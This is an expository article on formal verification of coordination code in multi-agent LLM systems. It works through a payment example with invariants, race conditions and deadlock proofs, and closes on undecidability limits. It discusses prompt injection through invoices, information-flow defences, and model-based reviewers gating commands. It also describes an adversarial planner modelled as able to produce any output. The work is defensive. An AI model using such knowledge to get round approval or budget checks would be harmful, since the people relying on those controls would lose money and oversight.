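# Formal verification of coordination logic in multi-component AI systems: what can be proved and what cannot

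## Coordination code in AI systems and what a formal proof says about it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a design for one, has a stated property in every possible run, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Tests cover only the runs that someone tried. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on such proofs for software in which several processes run at once, where an error may appear only when events happen in one rare order.

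In many current AI systems, one language model draws up a plan, other models carry out parts of it, tools change files or move money, people approve some of the actions, and ordinary program code connects these components. This coordination code determines which component acts, with what data and permissions, and in what order. Because it is ordinary software, methods for verifying concurrent programs apply to it, but they mostly do not apply to the models, whose behaviour comes from training.

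### The parts of a multi-component system

A language model on its own only turns text into text. To make it act, a program sends it a task and a list of tools, checks its reply for a request to use one, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Engineers call this program a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems, roughly four million lines, most of them built for programming work. It describes each system in terms of the same seven subsystems, including this loop, the tools, memory, permissions and the orchestration of other agents. Nine of the eleven let one agent hand work to others.

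*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) lists the usual arrangements of components. In an orchestrator-worker system, a central agent plans and steers while workers carry out the subtasks. A planner-executor system adds rounds of revision. The components often share memory through files, database tables or message queues. In Hermes, one of the eleven harnesses, separate processes can coordinate through a common database. Where two processes might change the same record, the code can use a lock, which only one process can hold at a time.

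Coordination code and learned components handle different kinds of work. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) assigns looping, branching, sequencing and error handling to deterministic code, because their correctness depends on exact execution, and assigns language understanding, summarizing and judgment to probabilistic components. Each piece of coordination code is deterministic on its own, but several pieces running at once can still interleave in many orders.

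A sentence in a model's instructions belongs to the learned side, even if it reads like a rule. Written guidance is context that the model may or may not follow, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, and a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. A proof therefore can't rely on "Never spend more than 100" in a prompt, but it can rely on the same limit in the code of the payment function.

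Some products combine code with a language model's judgement. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second language model reviews certain commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Barbaste and colleagues found that the code around this reviewer blocks the command if the verdict comes late or in the wrong format. A proof about that code could establish that no such command runs without a favourable verdict, but not that the verdict is sound.

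All this code also changes quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A proof about one release may not hold for the next.

### A payment system as an example

Suppose a company lets an AI system pay bills from a budget of 100. A planning model reads invoices and proposes payments, each with a number, a payee and an amount. A person approves or rejects each proposal. Two executors, running concurrently, then pay the approved bills from the same budget. The executors may contain models of their own, but money moves only through a payment function in the coordination code.

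The system has two rules. Under the approval rule, no executor makes a payment without that payment's own approval. Under the budget rule, total spending never exceeds 100.

Real payment systems for agents have similar parts. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. An open payment mandate holds the user's constraints, such as a budget, and a closed one authorizes a specific amount for a finalized checkout. According to *ActWithin* (2026), AP2 also specifies cumulative budgets, and its guidance for implementers describes deterministic checks around the agent's signing key so that mandates do not overlap. Overlap is also the danger with two executors, because if both check the budget before either pays, each payment can be within budget while their total exceeds it.

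### States, steps and properties

To prove properties of the system, we first model it as a state machine. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes a state machine as a set of states, a set of correct initial states, a relation that gives the possible next states from any state, and a formula for what must eventually happen. A state is the value of every variable at one moment. In the payment system, the variables are the lists of proposals, approvals and payments, the holder of any lock, and the point each executor has reached in its program. A step is one indivisible change, such as adding an entry to the list of approvals.

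The models and the person are represented as nondeterministic choices, which are steps that may take any allowed value. The planner's step may add any proposal, and the approver's step may accept or reject it. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a blog post on this technique, describes a model that may return any possible string at every step. A property proved this way holds for the current model, its successor, and a model that an attacker has manipulated. The post also raises the objection that some of the failures found may need outputs no real model would produce, and that these are hard to tell from genuine flaws. This objection is weaker where money is at stake and outsiders write the invoices, because an attacker will look for those unusual outputs.

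A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or never do, together with what it may assume. Let *Approved* be the list of approvals and *Paid* the list of payments. The two rules become:

- Approval rule: every entry in *Paid* matches an entry in *Approved* in number, payee and amount, and no number occurs twice in *Paid*.
- Budget rule: the sum of the amounts in *Paid* is at most 100.

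Writing the rules this way raises questions that the English left open. Do bank fees count towards the 100? Can the approver withdraw an approval, and until when? Someone has to answer them, and a proof can be valid even if it relies on a wrong answer. Getting the specification right is hard in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck; on one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language with the meaning intact.

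The specification also rests on environment assumptions, which are conditions outside the proved code that the proof takes as given. The payment system needs at least three: the bank carries out each instruction exactly once, only the approver can add to *Approved*, and there is no other route to the account. If a network library silently repeats an instruction after a timeout and the bank pays twice, the company loses money even though the proof is still correct, because *Paid* shows only one payment.

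An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. Both rules are meant to be invariants, but proving one usually requires a stronger condition than the rule itself. Lamport explains why using the idea of an inductive invariant, which every step must preserve from any state that satisfies it, even a state that no run can reach. "The sum is at most 100" is not inductive. If 80 is already spent and one executor is about to pay 30, the condition holds, but the next step breaks it. The prover has to find a condition that excludes such states, perhaps by also counting money that an executor has claimed but not yet paid, and then show that the code preserves it.

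Both rules are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every approval ends in a payment or a recorded refusal. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the distinction precisely, treating a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that run already makes the violation permanent. Once the system has spent 101, nothing it does later can undo the violation. For a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite run can refute it. An approval that has waited a year might still lead to a payment tomorrow. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

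The distinction matters when reading a verification result, because a system that never pays anything satisfies both of the company's rules. Ruling out such a system requires a liveness proof. This typically identifies a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of approvals ahead of a given one in the queue. It also needs further assumptions, for instance that the bank eventually answers.

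A deadlock is a state in which components wait for each other and none can continue. Suppose that a payment requires one lock on the budget and another on the payment list. If one executor takes the budget lock while another takes the list lock, each waits for the other's lock. The bills go unpaid, although no money is misdirected. Freedom from deadlock is a safety property because a finite run is enough to demonstrate a deadlock.

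The state machine described so far is a design, but the company runs code. A refinement proof connects the two by showing that every behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the more abstract design. A payment may be a single step in the design but takes many in the code, where an executor acquires a lock, reads the total, contacts the bank, writes a record and releases the lock. The proof maps each state of the code to a state of the design and shows that each code step either matches a design step or leaves the design state unchanged. Without refinement, a proof about the design does not show that the programmers built what they designed.

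Even a complete refinement proof applies to the running system only if the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the libraries and the hardware are correct. Together, these make up the trusted computing base. The verification boundary separates the code that proofs cover from the code that engineers trust without proof. In the payment system, the budget arithmetic and the locking might be inside this boundary, and the database and the bank's software library outside it.

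### Three ways to establish a property

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a formal model for one that breaks a property. The checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible step until it either exhausts the states or finds a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied model checking to protocols for groups of language-model agents, representing each choice a language model makes as an explicit either/or branch. In one task, with seven agents, six locks and 17 message channels, the checker found a deadlock that began when a central agent stopped before another had finished its revisions. After two repairs, the checker searched 7.7 million states and found no violation. The user has to supply the formal model, the properties and usually some bounds, such as the longest permitted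 message queue or, for the payment system, a maximum number of proposals. The result holds for the formal model within those bounds, and does not show that the deployed code matches the model.

A machine-checked proof removes the bounds. A person or an AI system writes an argument that covers any number of executors and any amounts, and a program such as Lean, Rocq or Verus checks every step. For a safety property, the argument usually states an inductive invariant and shows that each kind of step preserves it. With several processes, the proof must also show that no process disturbs the facts on which another relies. This makes proofs about even small programs laborious. Lamport notes that if two processes each add 1 to a shared number and stop, proving that they add 2 in total requires the reasoning about each process to mention how far the other has got. The user therefore needs a specification,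 a strong enough invariant, and the patience or automation to complete the proof. If the proof is about a design, the code still needs a refinement proof.

Correctness by construction makes a violating program impossible to write. Strict type systems offer a simple form of this. In Rust, for example, a payment function can require a value of type "approval", which only the approval module can create and which the function uses up. Within that program, code that tries to pay twice with one approval does not compile. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies the idea to groups of agents. The user writes one global workflow, and a translation derives a separate program for each participant, with a receive for every send. Where one participant's choice affects another, the translation adds a message to announce it. For example,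 if A tosses a coin to determine whether a loop continues, and B must do one piece of work per round, B needs a message to determine whether there is another round. The researchers proved, using Lean to check the proof, that the resulting programs never deadlock, whatever the models return, provided that each result has the declared type. However, the user must write the system in the researchers' language and gets only the guarantees it provides. The language can ensure that a payment comes after its approval, but its general guarantee does not include the budget rule.

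### Origins in concurrent programs and multi-agent logic

The methods are much older than language models. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove properties of a single sequential program by attaching a formula to each point in its flowchart, and in 1975 Edward Ashcroft brought the idea of invariance to parallel programs. Susan Owicki and David Gries published a related method in 1976. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) generalized Floyd's approach to several processes and introduced the terms safety and liveness for programs. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that he became interested after a referee found an error in a simple algorithm he had written quickly for mutual exclusion, the problem that locks solve. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic, a notation for "always" and "eventually", to computer science in 1977, and in the early 1990s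 Lamport built on it to create TLA+, the specification language behind the checker in *TraceFix*.

A separate line of research developed logics for describing what groups of autonomous software agents can do and know. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 2002, can express that the planner and one executor have no joint strategy that guarantees spending above 100 whatever the other agents do. It remains the dominant specification language for tools that verify multi-agent systems, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026). Epistemic logics can express what an agent can know, such as whether the other executor has already paid a bill. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) traces current work on language-model agents to this tradition. One example of this work is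 AgentVerify, which checks temporal-logic properties of the orchestration code and treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside it.

### What the two rules leave open

The approval rule and the budget rule concern lists and sums that the coordination code maintains, so a proof can establish that they hold for every output of the planning model. No variable in the program records who really sent the invoice or what the company owes, so the proof cannot show that the approved payee is the right one. If the planner proposes a payment to a fraudster and the person approves it, the payment satisfies both rules.

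The protection the approval rule gives thus depends on the approver, and the evidence about human approvers is discouraging. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement, itself a learned component, that blocked 89% of the same commands. A rule that no command runs without approval would have held in every session, even when the tester approved the dangerous command.

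Engineers can settle part of the open question by adding a rule to the code. If the company keeps a register of known suppliers, the third rule can be "every payee is in the register", which is as provable as the other two. A fraudster who is not in the register then gets nothing, even if the approver is careless. Someone then has to check by other means that the register is accurate.

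## Mathematical results: what holds whatever the models output

A proof about the payment system can cover every possible planner because the formal model replaces the planner with a nondeterministic choice. Each run of the real system corresponds to the run of the formal model in which every choice takes the value the planner returned. So if no run of the formal model spends more than 100, no run of the real system does.

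*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) puts everything unpredictable into a single list, which it calls an oracle trace. The list includes model outputs, random numbers, human decisions, clock times and the order in which simultaneous proposals reach the program. The program reads the next entry whenever it needs one of these values. A theorem that holds for every such list therefore holds for every model, every approver and every order of events.

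The argument fails if the language model can act in a way that the formal model omits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the language model as an adversary and assumes only that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. A planner with a command line on the machine that stores the bank password would violate this assumption, because it could pay without using the payment function. In *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling what data agents may use and where they may send it, the model can propose any call but "cannot manufacture authorization". The guarantee depends on the engine that checks the calls, the declared rules for each tool, the sources of authority that the engine consults, and the functions that clean or convert data.

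Liveness properties rarely hold when the planner's output may take any value, because the planner may then produce useless proposals forever. "Every bill is eventually paid" is therefore false in the formal model. Metere's combined guarantee likewise does not cover the model's freedom to refuse to act. Proving that bills get paid requires an assumption about the planner that cannot be proved from the coordination code.

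### The budget rule: proof, race and repair

Let *S* be the sum of the amounts in *Paid*, with *S* = 0 at the start. Suppose first that the payment function checks the budget and makes the payment in one indivisible step:

- pay(*a*): if *a* > 0 and *S* + *a* ≤ 100, add *a* to *S*; otherwise refuse.

Induction on the number of steps proves that *S* ≤ 100 in every state of every run. At the start, *S* is 0. If *S* ≤ 100 in some state, it is still at most 100 after any possible next step. A successful payment raises *S* to *S* + *a*, but only after the function has checked that *S* + *a* ≤ 100. Proposals, approvals, refusals and all other steps leave *S* unchanged. The proof does not depend on where *a* came from, so the bound holds whatever amount the planner proposes.

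The condition *a* > 0 matters too, although this induction would work without it. A "payment" of −50 would lower the recorded total and allow another 50 to leave the account. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports a similar bug in a Python library that gives agents budgets. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative allowance.

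In practice a payment takes several steps. Suppose each executor first copies *S* into a private variable, *r*₁ or *r*₂, and later compares this copy with the budget before it pays. With 60 already spent and two approved bills of 30, the following run is possible:

| Step | *S* | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | – | – |
| Executor 1 reads the total | 60 | 60 | – |
| Executor 2 reads the total | 60 | 60 | 60 |
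| Executor 1 finds 60 + 30 ≤ 100 and pays 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Executor 2 finds 60 + 30 ≤ 100 and pays 30 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

Both bills had approval, and both models behaved normally. The induction fails at the last step. *S* is 90, which satisfies the rule, but Executor 2 checks *r*₂ instead of *S*. The original argument holds only if *r*₂ = *S* at the moment of payment, and Executor 1's payment has just changed *S*. Tests may miss the error because it appears only if one executor reads the total between the other's read and payment.

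One repair is a lock that an executor holds from the read until after the payment. The invariant then has two additional parts: at most one executor holds the lock, and if the holder has read the total but not yet paid, its copy equals *S*. Only the holder can change *S*, so its copy stays current until it pays, and checking the copy is equivalent to checking *S*. But the other executors must wait while the holder communicates with the bank. The Sensing & Reasoning Lab at Rutgers University also warns in its description of TraceFix that poorly specified locking replaces races with deadlocks.

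In a different repair, executors claim money before they spend it. Let *R* be the total of all open claims. A claim for *a* succeeds only if *S* + *R* + *a* ≤ 100, and it adds *a* to *R* in the same indivisible step. The new invariant is *S* + *R* ≤ 100. A successful claim preserves it because of the check. A payment moves *a* from *R* to *S* and leaves the sum unchanged, while a cancelled claim lowers the sum. Because *R* is never negative, *S* ≤ 100 follows. In the run above, Executor 1 claims 30, and Executor 2's claim then fails because 60 + 30 + 30 = 120. Only the claim and the bookkeeping have to be indivisible, so the bank's payment can be slow. However, an executor may cancel a claim only after confirming that the bank did not pay, and a timeout does not confirm this.

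The company could also avoid the shared total. In Concordat, when one agent hands work to another, it also hands over part of its budget, and the library subtracts that part from the first agent's budget. Two executors with 50 each cannot together spend more than 100, and neither needs to read a shared total. This is less flexible, because neither can pay a bill of 60 even when the other has spent nothing.

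### Properties of states and single runs

Induction works for many rules besides budgets. The following table gives the main kinds, with the payment system as the example.

| Property | Precise statement | In the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | In every reachable state, for *i* ≠ *j*, components *i* and *j* are not both in the protected section | Two executors never hold the budget lock together |
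| Ordering | If step *k* of a run is action *b* on item *x*, some earlier step *j* < *k* is action *a* on *x* | Approval of a bill comes before its payment |
| Authorisation | *C*(*τ*) ⊆ *D*, where *C*(*τ*) is the set of capabilities used in run *τ* and *D* is the permitted set | Executors can pay bills but cannot edit the supplier register |
| Bounded resources | At every point in a run, the sum of all costs so far is at most *B* | Spending stays within 100 |
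| Deadlock freedom | Every reachable state is either final or allows another step | Executors never wait for each other forever |

For ordering, the state must include a record of past events, such as the list *Approved*. Concordat uses a simpler record, the current state of a protocol. Each protocol has a finite set of states, including a start state and some final states, and a table of which actions are legal in each state and where they lead. In Sikaroudi's refund example, the agent can propose a refund only in the state "verified". The proposal leads to the state "awaiting approval", and only a person's decision leads from there to "refunded". An action that is illegal in the current state has no effect.

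The statement of authorisation in the table covers actions that the system carries out, since only those can affect the company's money. Metere's definition is stricter and also counts requests that the software denied. No proof about the coordination code can stop a model from requesting a forbidden tool, so Metere adds a typed interface in front of the tools to reject calls outside the permitted set.

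Concordat also requires that every state of a protocol can reach a final state. This is stronger than deadlock freedom because it excludes loops with no exit as well as states with no next step. But it guarantees only that a legal path to a final state exists. If a model's output always selects another round of a loop, the protocol never finishes, and if a person never answers an approval request, the refund stays pending.

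### Noninterference

Invoices can contain text written to manipulate the planner, an attack known as prompt injection. The company might want a guarantee that nothing in an invoice can change the bank details in its supplier register. Checking this requires comparing two runs, because a single run does not show what the register would have contained after a different invoice. If two runs start with the same trusted data and differ only in the invoices, the register must be the same in both. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It can also express secrecy, by requiring that the company's messages to suppliers be the same in two runs that differ only in its bank balance.

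Replacing the model with a free choice of output does not work for proving noninterference. Suppose the planner sees the balance and writes an email to a supplier. In the formalization, it can write any email regardless of the balance, so the set of possible emails is the same for every balance and the system looks secure. But a real planner that copies the balance into the email still leaks it. The proof has to treat each model as a function from its input to an output, or to a probability distribution over outputs. It has to hold for every such function and show that hidden data never enters the input of any call whose result outsiders can see.

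Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a theorem of this kind for a small programming language for agents. Each value in the language carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and a result inherits the labels of whatever influenced it. The conversation with the model has a label too, so an answer given after the model has read a secret counts as secret. Write *c*₀ ~ₘ *c*₁ if two starting configurations look the same to an observer who sees only data up to level *m*, and write *D*ₘ(*c*) for the probability distribution of what that observer sees at the end. Ideally the theorem would be:

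- if *c*₀ ~ₘ *c*₁, then *D*ₘ(*c*₀) = *D*ₘ(*c*₁).

The theorem guarantees only that the two distributions are compatible, meaning that some third distribution, with total probability at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. They may not be equal, because a secret may affect whether the program finishes. If both programs always finish, the distributions are equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two programs' probabilities of not finishing.

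The proof constructs the third distribution with a modified interpreter, which skips a computation and returns an empty value as soon as the computation's label rises above *m*. It never uses the hidden data, so it produces the same distribution from *c*₀ and *c*₁, and it finishes at least as often as the original. Lean has checked the proof, and the interpreter in the theorem is the same program that calls the language model. The proof represents the network call as an arbitrary function, and the theorem covers all such functions. The only assumption about the model is that its answers depend only on the conversation the program sends. A service that carried information from one conversation into another would violate this assumption.

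Such precision is useful because informal tracking of data misses leaks. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and clears it only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program leaves the flag alone, so a tracker that labels only what the program changes still treats the flag as public, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this sort in CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) model the agent's loop, treating the language model as a function, and show what such labels can enforce. Their result combines safety properties with explicit secrecy, which covers data that a program passes along directly but not leaks through its choice of branch. They argue that this is enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

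Strict noninterference would also stop the company from paying its bills, because an invoice has to influence the payment. Garby and colleagues' language has an instruction, *endorse*, that relabels untrusted data as trusted at a visible place in the program. Their theorem guarantees secrecy however the program uses *endorse*, but the protection against untrusted data no longer applies where it is used. The programmer can limit the damage by endorsing only a choice from a short list. If the model sorts an email into one of eight categories, an attacker who controls the email controls at most three bits. In the payment system, the person's approval acts as an endorsement, but without such a limit on what it lets through.

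### Deadlock freedom by construction

Proving that a group of agents cannot deadlock usually takes a new argument for each program. Bollig and colleagues give a single proof for every program written in their workflow language. Besides putting steps in sequence, the language has four constructs: a message, a local action, a conditional and a loop. An action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the proof treats all of them as unknown functions with declared types. Every conditional and loop names one participant as its owner, who alone decides which way it goes. Part of the payment system might look like this:

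```
act Planner: proposal = plan(invoices)
msg Planner(proposal) -> Approver(proposal)
act Approver: ok = review(proposal)
if ok@Approver then {
  msg Approver(proposal) -> Executor(proposal)
  act Executor: receipt = pay(proposal)
} else {
  act Approver: note = record_refusal(proposal)
}
```

Projection produces one local program per participant and puts each action only in the program of the participant who performs it. At a conditional, the owner evaluates the condition and sends the result to every other participant who appears in either branch. The executor's program therefore begins by waiting for a control message from the approver. If the message is "true", the executor receives the proposal and pays. If it is "false", the executor does nothing. The planner appears in neither branch, so it gets no control message.

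These extra messages are unavoidable in general. In the coin-tossing example from the previous section, if A sends no message, B cannot distinguish a run with two rounds from a run with three, so it cannot do the right amount of work in both.

Control messages also ensure that components accept messages in the right order. In another of the researchers' examples, a planner sends its plan to a reviewer and an executor, which work at the same time and report to an orchestrator. If the orchestrator accepts whatever arrives first, it may take the executor's result before the review, and the run then cannot finish as the workflow requires. A control message signals that a review is coming, so the orchestrator waits for it before accepting the executor's result.

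To state the theorem, let ⟦*P*⟧ be the set of complete executions that workflow *P* describes and ⟦*D*⟧ the set of complete executions of its local programs. Let erase(*M*) be execution *M* without the control messages. For every well-typed workflow *P*:

- for every *M* in ⟦*P*⟧, there is an *M*′ in ⟦*D*⟧ with erase(*M*′) = *M*;
- for every *M*′ in ⟦*D*⟧, erase(*M*′) is in ⟦*P*⟧.

The local programs thus do everything the workflow describes and nothing else. It follows that they cannot deadlock, in the sense that every partial execution can be continued to a complete one. The hard case in the proof is steps in sequence, because one participant may still be on the first part of a workflow while another has started the second. Even then, the first part can always finish in a way that fits with whatever has already happened in the second.

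The theorem assumes that senders and receivers agree on the types of messages, each action returns a value of its declared type, and each condition uses only its owner's variables. It also assumes that channels deliver messages in the order sent and can hold any number of them. The mathematics covers only executions that end, so every call must return and every loop must stop. Bollig and colleagues leave non-returning model calls to future work. Lean has checked all the results. The Lean proof of the theorem, but not that of deadlock freedom, also assumes that ordinary data never has the special type that marks control messages.

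The proof assumes that calls return, so it does not cover some real deadlocks. If the action *pay* uses both the budget lock and the payment-list lock, two executors can still block each other as in the previous section's example, because the workflow language treats each action as a single step and does not represent the locks inside it. The Python implementation, ZipperGen, therefore guarantees deadlock freedom only for the coordination layer. Its code, including the threads and message queues, follows the definitions in the proof, but Lean did not check it.

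### Session types and choreographies

Bollig and colleagues draw on two older lines of research that also begin with a description of the whole system. One of them, multiparty session types, uses the description to check programs that people have written separately. The programmer writes a global type, which specifies who sends which kind of message to whom and in what order. Projection computes a local type for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type. If every program passes, no participant receives a message it cannot handle and the system does not deadlock. The central lemma, subject reduction, is that if programs *M* conform to global type *G* and a step turns *M* into *M*′, then *M*′ conforms to some *G*′ that *G* can reach.

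Many projections for session types reject some global types, for instance when a participant would have to act differently depending on a choice it receives no message about. Bollig and colleagues' projection always succeeds because it adds the missing message. Session types avoid these extra messages, but the designer must take more care.

Their theory is also easy to get wrong. In *What Is a Good Projection?* (2026), Masters and Yoshida report that Alceste Scalas and Nobuko Yoshida found flawed soundness proofs in several earlier papers, and *Less is More Revisited* (2024) traces the problem to subject reduction. Masters and Yoshida set out general conditions a projection must meet and applied them to published projections. They proved eight correct and showed that four others accept programs for which subject reduction fails. Anyone relying on such a guarantee for agents should therefore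 check which projection the tool uses.

Choreographic programming instead generates the participants' programs, as ZipperGen does. Qin, Peressotti and Montesi (2026), in *Mech*, formalized a choreographic language in more than 40,000 lines of Lean. The language includes a choice that depends on which message arrives first. They found that the rules sketched for this choice in the field's textbook could deadlock, and they replaced them. The choice can express a lock that goes to whichever executor requests it first, which is what the two executors in the payment system need. Bollig and colleagues' language has no direct equivalent of this lock, because each participant receives messages in an order fixed by its program. However, Qin and colleagues' theorem assumes that a sender waits until the receiver takes the message, while ZipperGen's senders can carry on.

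Neither line of research was developed for language models. Session types assume that every participant is a program that a type checker can examine, as Sikaroudi points out, but a language model is not such a program. ZipperGen and Concordat avoid this problem by having ordinary code follow the protocol and call the model only for particular decisions.

That works as long as one organization runs all the code. If a supplier's agent runs on the supplier's own computers, the company cannot make the agent execute its local program. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) notes that choreographies assume cooperative participants, and turns the protocol into a game by adding each agent's choices and preferences. One can then ask whether following the protocol is in the supplier's interest. The answer depends on guesses about the supplier's preferences and beliefs, so it is a prediction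 about behaviour and does not replace the deadlock theorem.

### Workflows that a model writes at run time

Bollig and colleagues' theorem applies to every well-typed workflow, including one that a language model composes while the system is running. ZipperGen checks the new workflow's syntax and types, derives the local programs and runs them, with the same guarantee against deadlock as for a workflow written by a person. The model only has to write one workflow, which is much easier than writing several programs that fit together. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses session types to constrain the changes that a language model makes to an existing protocol.

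A small experiment by Bollig and colleagues shows that a workflow can have this guarantee and still give the wrong answer. They asked six models, all now old, to write workflows that divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators. The models were instructed to make the whole answer 0 if the problem contained a division by zero. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts. Three models never produced a workflow that passed the checks. The other three produced 28 that did, and all 28 ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 passed the checks on its first attempt in all ten runs, but four of those workflows gave the wrong answer. The faulty workflows had replaced only the division with 0, and so returned −10.

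Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem also covers code that a model writes during a run, whatever that code contains. The code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model had already read an untrusted web page, everything the code computes counts as untrusted, and a payment function that accepts only trusted arguments will reject it.

The approval rule does not carry over so easily, because nothing in the types requires an approver between the planner and the executor. A generated workflow can be free of deadlock and still send a proposal straight from one to the other. The company could replace *pay* in the model's list of actions with a single action that asks for approval and then pays. It could also check each new workflow against the rule before running it. Concordat does something similar when a programmer extends an existing agent. It searches all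 combinations of states in the old and new protocols, and rejects the extension if the new protocol can reach an outcome by a route that the old one did not allow. In Sikaroudi's example, a refund agent with an added "instant refund" tool fails this check, and the error message lists the steps that the tool would skip: identity check, proposal and human approval.

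## Mathematical results: what no proof or algorithm can deliver

ZipperGen can check any workflow a model writes because its workflow language is small. If the planner could write payment code in Python and run it with direct access to the bank, whether that code obeys the budget rule would be undecidable. This means that no algorithm could give the correct answer in finite time for every program, though individual programs may still be easy to check.

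### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the run ever ends. The same reasoning applies to the budget rule. Take any program *Q* that cannot itself make payments, and build this executor:

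- run *Q*; if *Q* finishes, pay 101.

The executor breaks the budget rule if and only if *Q* finishes. An algorithm that correctly determined whether each executor breaks the rule would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. In one example, a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would also prove the conjecture. For a rule of the form "never do this", an algorithm can eventually confirm every violation by running the program until the violation happens, but no algorithm can confirm every program that complies. For "answer every request eventually",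 no algorithm can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every program that complies, because a program may ignore a request after answering a thousand others, or may still answer one that it has left pending.

These results don't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the induction for the payment function. An incomplete checker can still be useful if it rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, works this way, so it rejects some safe programs. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker fails to certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe only if it finds one. It is longer than the checker by only a fixed amount.

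Rice's theorem also matters less for coordination code than for software in general. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) points out that the theorem concerns programs whose variables have an infinite range, while programs that solve coordination problems typically use flags and small counters. Such a system has finitely many states, so a checker can in principle search them all. This no longer holds if the queues between components can grow without limit, or if the number of components can.

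### Queues without a maximum length

Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, studied processes that each have finitely many states and exchange messages through unbounded queues. No algorithm can decide for every protocol of this kind whether it can deadlock, whether a given message can arrive while its receiver is in a given state, or whether the queues stay below some fixed length.

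The proof uses the queues as a computer's memory. One process sends the memory's contents, symbol by symbol, to a second process, which sends each symbol back. As the symbols go past, the first process changes the one at the computer's current position, so each full circulation carries out one step of a computation. The memory is unlimited because the queues are, and the protocol reaches a chosen state if and only if the computation ends.

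The arrangement of the queues determines whether this is possible. According to Herbreteau and Sutre's *Decidable Topologies for Communicating Systems*, an algorithm can decide which states are reachable if and only if the connections form no loop, regardless of which way messages travel. In the payment system, a line of queues from planner to approver to executor has no loop. If the executor also sends receipts back to the planner, the line becomes a loop, and no algorithm works for all programs that might run on it.

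Real queues have limits, and Brand and Zafiropulo note that the problem is solvable if every queue has a fixed maximum length, as in TraceFix's formal models. Engineers can build the limit into the code, for example by making a sender wait while its queue holds 100 messages. A model checker's result then covers every run, but the waiting can cause new deadlocks, which the checker must look for. Bollig and colleagues' theorem allows unbounded queues because their translation produces only programs that cannot deadlock, so no algorithm has to check those programs for deadlock.

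### Any number of components

A coordination program that lets agents create other agents may have three executors or three hundred, and checking it with three does not establish that it works with four. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every family of finite-state systems with 1, 2, 3, … components, whether all the systems in the family satisfy a given property.

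Esparza sketches a proof in which every component runs the same small program, stores one cell of a computer's memory, and exchanges messages with its left and right neighbours. If the computation ends, it has used some finite number *N* of cells, so the system with *N* components reaches the unsafe state. If the computation never ends, no system in the family reaches that state.

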